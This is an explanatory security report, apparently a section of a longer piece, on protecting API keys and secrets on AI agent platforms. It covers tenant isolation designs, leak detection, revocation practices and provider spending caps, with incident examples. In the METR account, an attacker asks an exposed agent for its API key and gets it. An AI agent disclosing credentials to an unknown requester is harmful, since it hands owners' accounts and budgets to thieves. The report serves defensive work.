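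The table covers three intruders. A database reader has copied the stored data, perhaps from a backup. A platform administrator is an employee or someone who has taken over an employee's access. The third is another customer's program, which tries to cross the boundary between tenants.

| Design | Stops a database reader? | Stops a platform administrator? | Stops code in another tenant? | Main cost |
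|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each tenant | Yes | No | Only if the key service verifies the tenant | More keys to manage |
| Customer-held key | Yes | Only once the customer refuses access | Only if requests prove which tenant they serve | Agents stop if the customer's key service fails |
| Decryption only in the tenant's workload | Yes | Only with suitable hardware and controlled updates | Yes, unless it also enters that workload | Harder updates and repairs |
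| Separate cells and administrators | Limits the loss to one cell | Limits the loss to one cell | Limits the loss to one cell | Duplicate systems and staff |
| Write-only secrets | No | In the dashboard, but not on the servers | No | Users can't recover a lost value |

These answers assume that the platform keeps the encryption keys outside the database. If it does, someone who can read only the database can't decrypt the secrets, even if all customers share a single key. If each customer has a separate key, a thief who steals one can decrypt only that customer's secrets. Separate keys don't stop an administrator who can ask the key service to use each key in turn.

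They also don't necessarily stop another tenant's code. The intruder Cooper and colleagues describe started in a build at Railway and then decrypted other customers' variables. To keep tenants apart, the key service must verify that a request for one tenant's secrets comes from that tenant's job, not just from the platform.

The cost of giving each tenant a separate key depends on where the keys are stored. If a key service charges a dollar per key each month, keys for 10,000 tenants cost $10,000 a month. The platform can reduce this by storing the tenant keys itself, encrypted under one master key, but anyone who can use the master key can then unlock all of them. Separate keys also make it easier to delete a customer's data, because destroying the key makes even old backups unreadable. For the same reason, if a key is deleted by accident, the customer's data can't be recovered from those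 backups.

With **customer-held keys**, the platform needs approval from the customer's key service each time it decrypts anything. The customer gets a record of the requests and can refuse further ones without waiting for the platform to act. Composio plans to offer this. It would have helped customers who noticed the attack while it was happening, but it would not have protected tokens that the attackers had already read while the platform was using them. Composio asked affected customers to check about eight hours of GitHub activity, so a small company that discovered the problem in the morning might have had little time to act.

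The customer also has to keep the key service running, because its agents can't use their accounts without it. Losing the key would be inconvenient but usually not disastrous, since users can sign in again and create new API keys. Recovery is harder for a private key that can't be replaced, such as one that controls a cryptocurrency wallet.

**Decrypting only inside the tenant's workload** means the platform's shared systems never handle readable secrets. A small broker for each tenant can do the decryption and still keep secrets away from the agent's code. *Caging the Agents* describes a similar arrangement, with the credentials in a separate container beside each agent. An intruder who takes over one agent can misuse its proxy but must break through another boundary to read the keys.

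An administrator may still be able to inspect the machine's memory. Jin and colleagues propose, but did not test, putting the broker in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can also prove which code it is running. Such hardware can shield secrets from the operating system, but somebody has to approve each new version of the broker. If the platform's administrators can approve any version, they can approve one that reveals the secrets. Engineers also lose some of their usual ways to diagnose faults because they can't look inside the protected area.

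**Cells** are separate copies of the platform that each serve a share of the customers. As in the earlier example of a store split into 20 parts, cells limit the largest loss only if they fail independently, so each needs its own keys, network access and administrators. Smithery's customers had separate apps, but these were not separate cells because a single credential controlled them all.

Context.ai's *Security Update* provides some evidence for the design. It says that the theft of OAuth tokens did not affect business customers whose products ran on a separate platform in their own environments. The claim comes from the company itself, and the attackers may not have tried to reach those customers. Still, one stolen platform credential should not have given access to deployments that shared no infrastructure. The design is considerably harder to run, because engineers have to update and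 monitor many installations, and each needs spare capacity. Sending the same update to all cells at once also recreates a common point of failure.

**Write-only secrets** take less work to add. A user can save or replace a secret but can't display it again, so someone who takes over the user's account can't read it there. Vercel's breach apparently didn't expose its sensitive variables, which work this way, but the setting doesn't protect secrets from an intruder on the servers or in the key service.

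Being unable to view a stored secret is inconvenient when a login fails or when a customer wants to move to another platform. Some users will therefore keep a second copy in a text file, where a thief could find it. Creating a new key at the outside service is safer, although a running program may need the old key to stay valid until the change is complete.

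## Detecting, revoking and capping the cost of stolen keys

Once a thief has a working key, the loss grows until the abuse stops or reaches a limit. Different parties control the intervals between the thief's first access, the discovery of the theft, the revocation of the key and the last abuse. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lost about $600,000 in model credits in 2026, nearly all of it before anyone noticed the theft.

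### Three weeks at METR

METR (2026) describes how a researcher ran AI agents on a personal server hosted by Amazon in March, using a vibe-coded web app. The researcher meant the app to be reachable from the internet only through a Google login, but a fault in the app silently turned off the login and left the server open for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of new websites for names that suggested agents or language models. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, then added an SSH key to the server so they could return.

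The API key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information. But the abuse lasted three weeks and averaged about $29,000 a day. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR couldn't spot the abuse from a growing bill. Its staff were also used to heavy usage and strange rate-limit errors from large evaluations, and not everyone could see the requests the developer had rejected on METR's dashboard. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on this kind of key.

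When METR realized that the usage didn't come from an evaluation, it traced the key to the server, shut the server down and replaced every credential on it. If METR had replaced only the API key, the attacker could have used the SSH key to return and take the new API key.

### Who controls each interval

| Interval | Who can shorten it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First access to detection | The owner, the issuer, or a code host that scans for keys | Three weeks at METR |
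| Detection to revocation | The owner or the issuer | 59 days for an xAI key |
| Revocation to last abuse | The issuer and the services that accept the credential | Until expiry, if a service doesn't check for revocation |

WorkOS's five-day gap also belongs in the first row. Detection achieves little if the warning goes to the wrong person, as happened at the AI company xAI. An employee had published a key that gave access to about 60 private and fine-tuned models. BeyondMachines' *xAI employee leaked private API key on GitHub exposing internal LLMs* reports that GitGuardian alerted the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

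### When the code host tells the issuer

GitHub's partnerships with issuers can shorten the first two intervals together. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, an issuer gives GitHub a pattern that matches its keys, a test account and a web address for reports. GitHub advises issuers to give keys a unique prefix and a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the key, so that its scanner can rule out lookalikes.

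GitHub then searches public npm packages and public repositories, including their issues, comments and wikis. When it finds a match, it sends the issuer the key and its location, with a signature that proves the report came from GitHub. The issuer can look up the key even if it stores only hashes of its keys. It then decides what to do. If the key is in a private repository with scanning turned on, GitHub alerts the repository's administrators and the person who committed the key.

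AI providers respond differently:

| Issuer | What happens to a key in a public repository |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI disables it |
| Anthropic | Anthropic disables it and emails the owner |
| Google (Gemini) | Google blocks newer keys that its systems identify as leaked |
| Volcengine | Volcengine emails the owner and leaves the key working |
| Lovable | GitHub reports it to Lovable, whose response is unspecified |
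| DeepSeek, Cohere | GitHub apparently alerts only the repository's users |

OpenAI joined in June 2021, when GitHub (2021) reported that keys were disabled within a few seconds of being found. OpenAI now also disables keys it finds elsewhere on the public internet or inside apps in app stores. Anthropic joined in August 2024, according to GitHub (2024), and Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* confirms that revocation is automatic. The entry for Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service, comes from a GitHub (2024) announcement and may be out of date. Lovable joined in August 2026.

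The last row is based on GitHub's *Secret protection expands default pattern support* (2025), which announced detectors for both companies' keys that autumn. The companies may have become GitHub partners since then. A partnership with DeepSeek could matter a great deal, because GitGuardian found 113,000 DeepSeek keys on GitHub in 2025.

Issuers don't always handle leaked keys as announced. GitHub (2024) wrote that Unkey, which provides API key management, would revoke leaked keys. According to Unkey's *GitHub Secret Scanning*, the company emails the owner but leaves the key active to keep customers' systems running.

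GitHub gives no figures on how much abuse these partnerships prevent. In Entro's test, thieves took an average of 17 minutes to try a leaked Amazon key, so an issuer that revokes keys within seconds should usually act before a thief does. A better test would compare abuse of leaked keys at issuers that revoke them automatically with abuse at issuers that only send a warning.

The partnerships also miss keys that never appear on GitHub or npm, such as METR's. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. A company can scan its own systems and revoke the keys it finds. GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* describes a tool that does this for Anthropic keys, but the tool needs an administrator key for the customer's account, which has a larger blast radius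 than most of the keys the tool would revoke.

### Blocking leaks and planting alarms

GitHub's push protection rejects a commit that contains a recognizable key before the key becomes public. GitHub turned this on by default for Mistral's keys in August 2026, including in free public repositories that use secret scanning, according to *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026). Contributors can override the block. Push protection also covers only the newest key formats that the scanner can identify with confidence, so an old key may get through, according to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* (2026) reports that GitHub also offers scanning inside AI coding agents before they commit code.

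Decoy credentials, or canaries, help detect thefts from private stores, which outside scanners cannot search. Researchers have used them to study thieves, and a platform can also place them among its customers' real keys. Legitimate programs have no reason to use a decoy, so even one attempt to use it is strong evidence of theft. If each store has its own decoys, the platform can also tell which store the thief opened.

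A thief who takes only some of the keys may miss the decoys. If Railway had created 100 decoy workspaces and its attacker had decrypted a random 1.85% of all workspaces, the attacker would have had about an 85% chance (1 − 0.9815¹⁰⁰) of decrypting at least one decoy. Railway's attacker wanted AI keys, so decoys that appeared to hold them would have been more likely targets. The key management service could have sent an alert at the decryption request, before the thief tried the key.

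If a thief copies a whole database, however, a decoy key triggers an alarm only when the thief tries it, and a careful thief might skip workspaces that look unused. The decoy studies show that thieves do try decoy keys, but they don't show how often decoys give a company its first warning of a real theft.

### Why replacing keys takes so long

Google advises customers with a leaked Gemini key to create a new key, update their application, check that it works and only then disable the old key. This order avoids an outage, but the thief can use the old key until it is disabled.

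The owner first has to find every program that uses the key. Copies may be on a developer's laptop, in a build system and on a hosting platform. A monthly reporting program may use a copy that everyone has forgotten. Sometimes the only way to find such a program is to disable the key and see what breaks.

In the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 users and eight credentials each, a complete theft would require 80,000 replacements. If the credentials came from eight issuers, the platform could send each issuer a list of 10,000 keys to revoke at once. Railway asked AI providers to revoke keys this way. Users would still have to install new keys, but the thief could not use the old ones in the meantime.

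An issuer can revoke only its own credentials. TechTarget reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and apps, revoked some exposed tokens after a break-in at the company but recommended that users refresh any key or token.

Even an issuer that controls all the keys may not want to cancel them at once. Developers had long put Google API keys in web pages as harmless project identifiers. In November 2025, the security company Truffle Security told Google that these keys could also be used to access the Gemini API. Google at first considered this intended behavior, according to Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. On May 7, 2026, Google began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant, and on June 19 it began rejecting all other unrestricted keys (Truffle Security, 2026). Starting with dormant keys caused the fewest outages,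 but the process took almost seven months from the first report.

### Should issuers revoke keys without asking?

The main argument for automatic revocation is that thieves can run up large charges before owners respond. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that a three-person company in Mexico saw its bill rise from the usual monthly amount to about $82,000 within two days in February 2026. That is roughly $1,700 an hour, so an owner who read a warning eight hours after it arrived would have lost almost $14,000 more. Few leaks cost this much, but the share of years-old secrets that still work shows that many owners never respond at all.

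The main argument against it is that revoking a key can stop a business's programs without notice, and the owner may not know why. A staff member wrote in *API key disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company did not email every owner whose key it disabled. In *API key is leaked*, on Google's forum, a user whose key had stopped working did not know where it had leaked.

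An attacker could also publish a stolen key to make the issuer revoke it. This objection is weaker, because the attacker would need the key first, and the owner should want the issuer to revoke a key that an attacker holds.

Some issuers take a middle course between only warning customers about leaked keys and automatically revoking them all. Zuplo, which makes a gateway for APIs, lets each customer choose between a warning and automatic revocation, according to GitHub (2022). Paddle, a payments company, may revoke a key if someone is already abusing it, according to Paddle's *Secret scanning*. Waiting for abuse avoids some unnecessary outages, but revocation comes too late if the thief's first request copies private data.

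Automatic revocation seems the better default for keys to AI models, because abuse quickly becomes expensive and a customer can create a new key in minutes. Customers whose programs must not stop could choose a warning instead and accept the cost of any abuse.

### Which providers enforce spending caps

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody detects the theft, but only if it rejects requests rather than just sending an alert. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer describes receiving a budget alert and still being charged until Google suspended the project.

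Four major providers now offer caps that stop requests:

| Provider | Monthly limit set by the provider | Hard cap the customer can set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Depends on usage tier | For the organization or a project |
| Anthropic | $500, $1,000 or $200,000; none on the Custom tier | For the organization or a workspace |
| Google (Gemini API) | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 to over $100,000 | For a project |
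| Mistral | Number of tokens, depending on usage tier | For a workspace |

OpenAI's spending caps have changed repeatedly. Willison (2024) welcomed a project cap that rejected requests above the limit. Later, a customer wrote in *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the limits only triggered notifications. OpenAI restored hard caps on July 22, 2026, according to Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026). According to OpenAI's current *Spend limits* page, entering an amount doesn't set a hard cap unless the customer also turns on enforcement.

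The spending limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* apply by default, but the highest is far above what many customers spend. They also reset each calendar month, so a three-week theft that starts mid-month could use up two monthly allowances, or as much as $400,000 on the Scale tier. Customers on the Custom tier, which has no fixed cap, have to arrange limits with Anthropic.

Google announced its project caps in March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*) and extended caps to Google Cloud's billing system in July (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts*). Each of these caps covers one service in one project, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says customers must pay for any use before the cap takes effect. One customer complained in *Feature Request* that caps take about ten minutes to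 start working. Even at the $100,000 a day that Google's investigators have seen, ten minutes would cost about $700, so having a cap matters much more than the delay.

### Rate limits and separate keys

Rate limits restrict how fast a thief can spend, but they have to be high enough for the owner's busiest minute, and a thief can use the key at that rate all day. Anthropic also limits how quickly usage can grow beyond its recent peak. These ramp limits slow a sudden burst, but a thief can increase usage a little every minute, and they don't apply to batch requests.

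Giving each agent its own key and spending cap limits losses better than sharing one key. Suppose a company has 200 agents that each spend $50 a month. If they share one key, its cap has to be above $10,000, and a thief who steals the key early in the month could spend most of that. If each agent has its own key capped at $100 a month, a thief with one key can spend no more than that. The theft is also easier to notice, because even $50 of abuse doubles that agent's usual bill.

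If the thief takes all 200 keys from one store, the separate caps add up to $20,000, so the company should also cap its total spending.

Provider settings don't always allow this many separate caps. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces by default, and according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, it offers per-user spending limits only for its coding tool. A model gateway can add the missing caps. *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets* (Philemon, McKenney and Zheng, 2026) describes how Vercel's gateway sets budgets for individual keys, projects and teams, and refuses further requests when a budget runs out.

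A hard cap can also interrupt the owner's work, since a thief who uses up the budget stops every program that shares it. The cap limits only the financial loss. An Anthropic workspace key can also be used to access files stored in that workspace, and a thief may be able to copy them without spending much.
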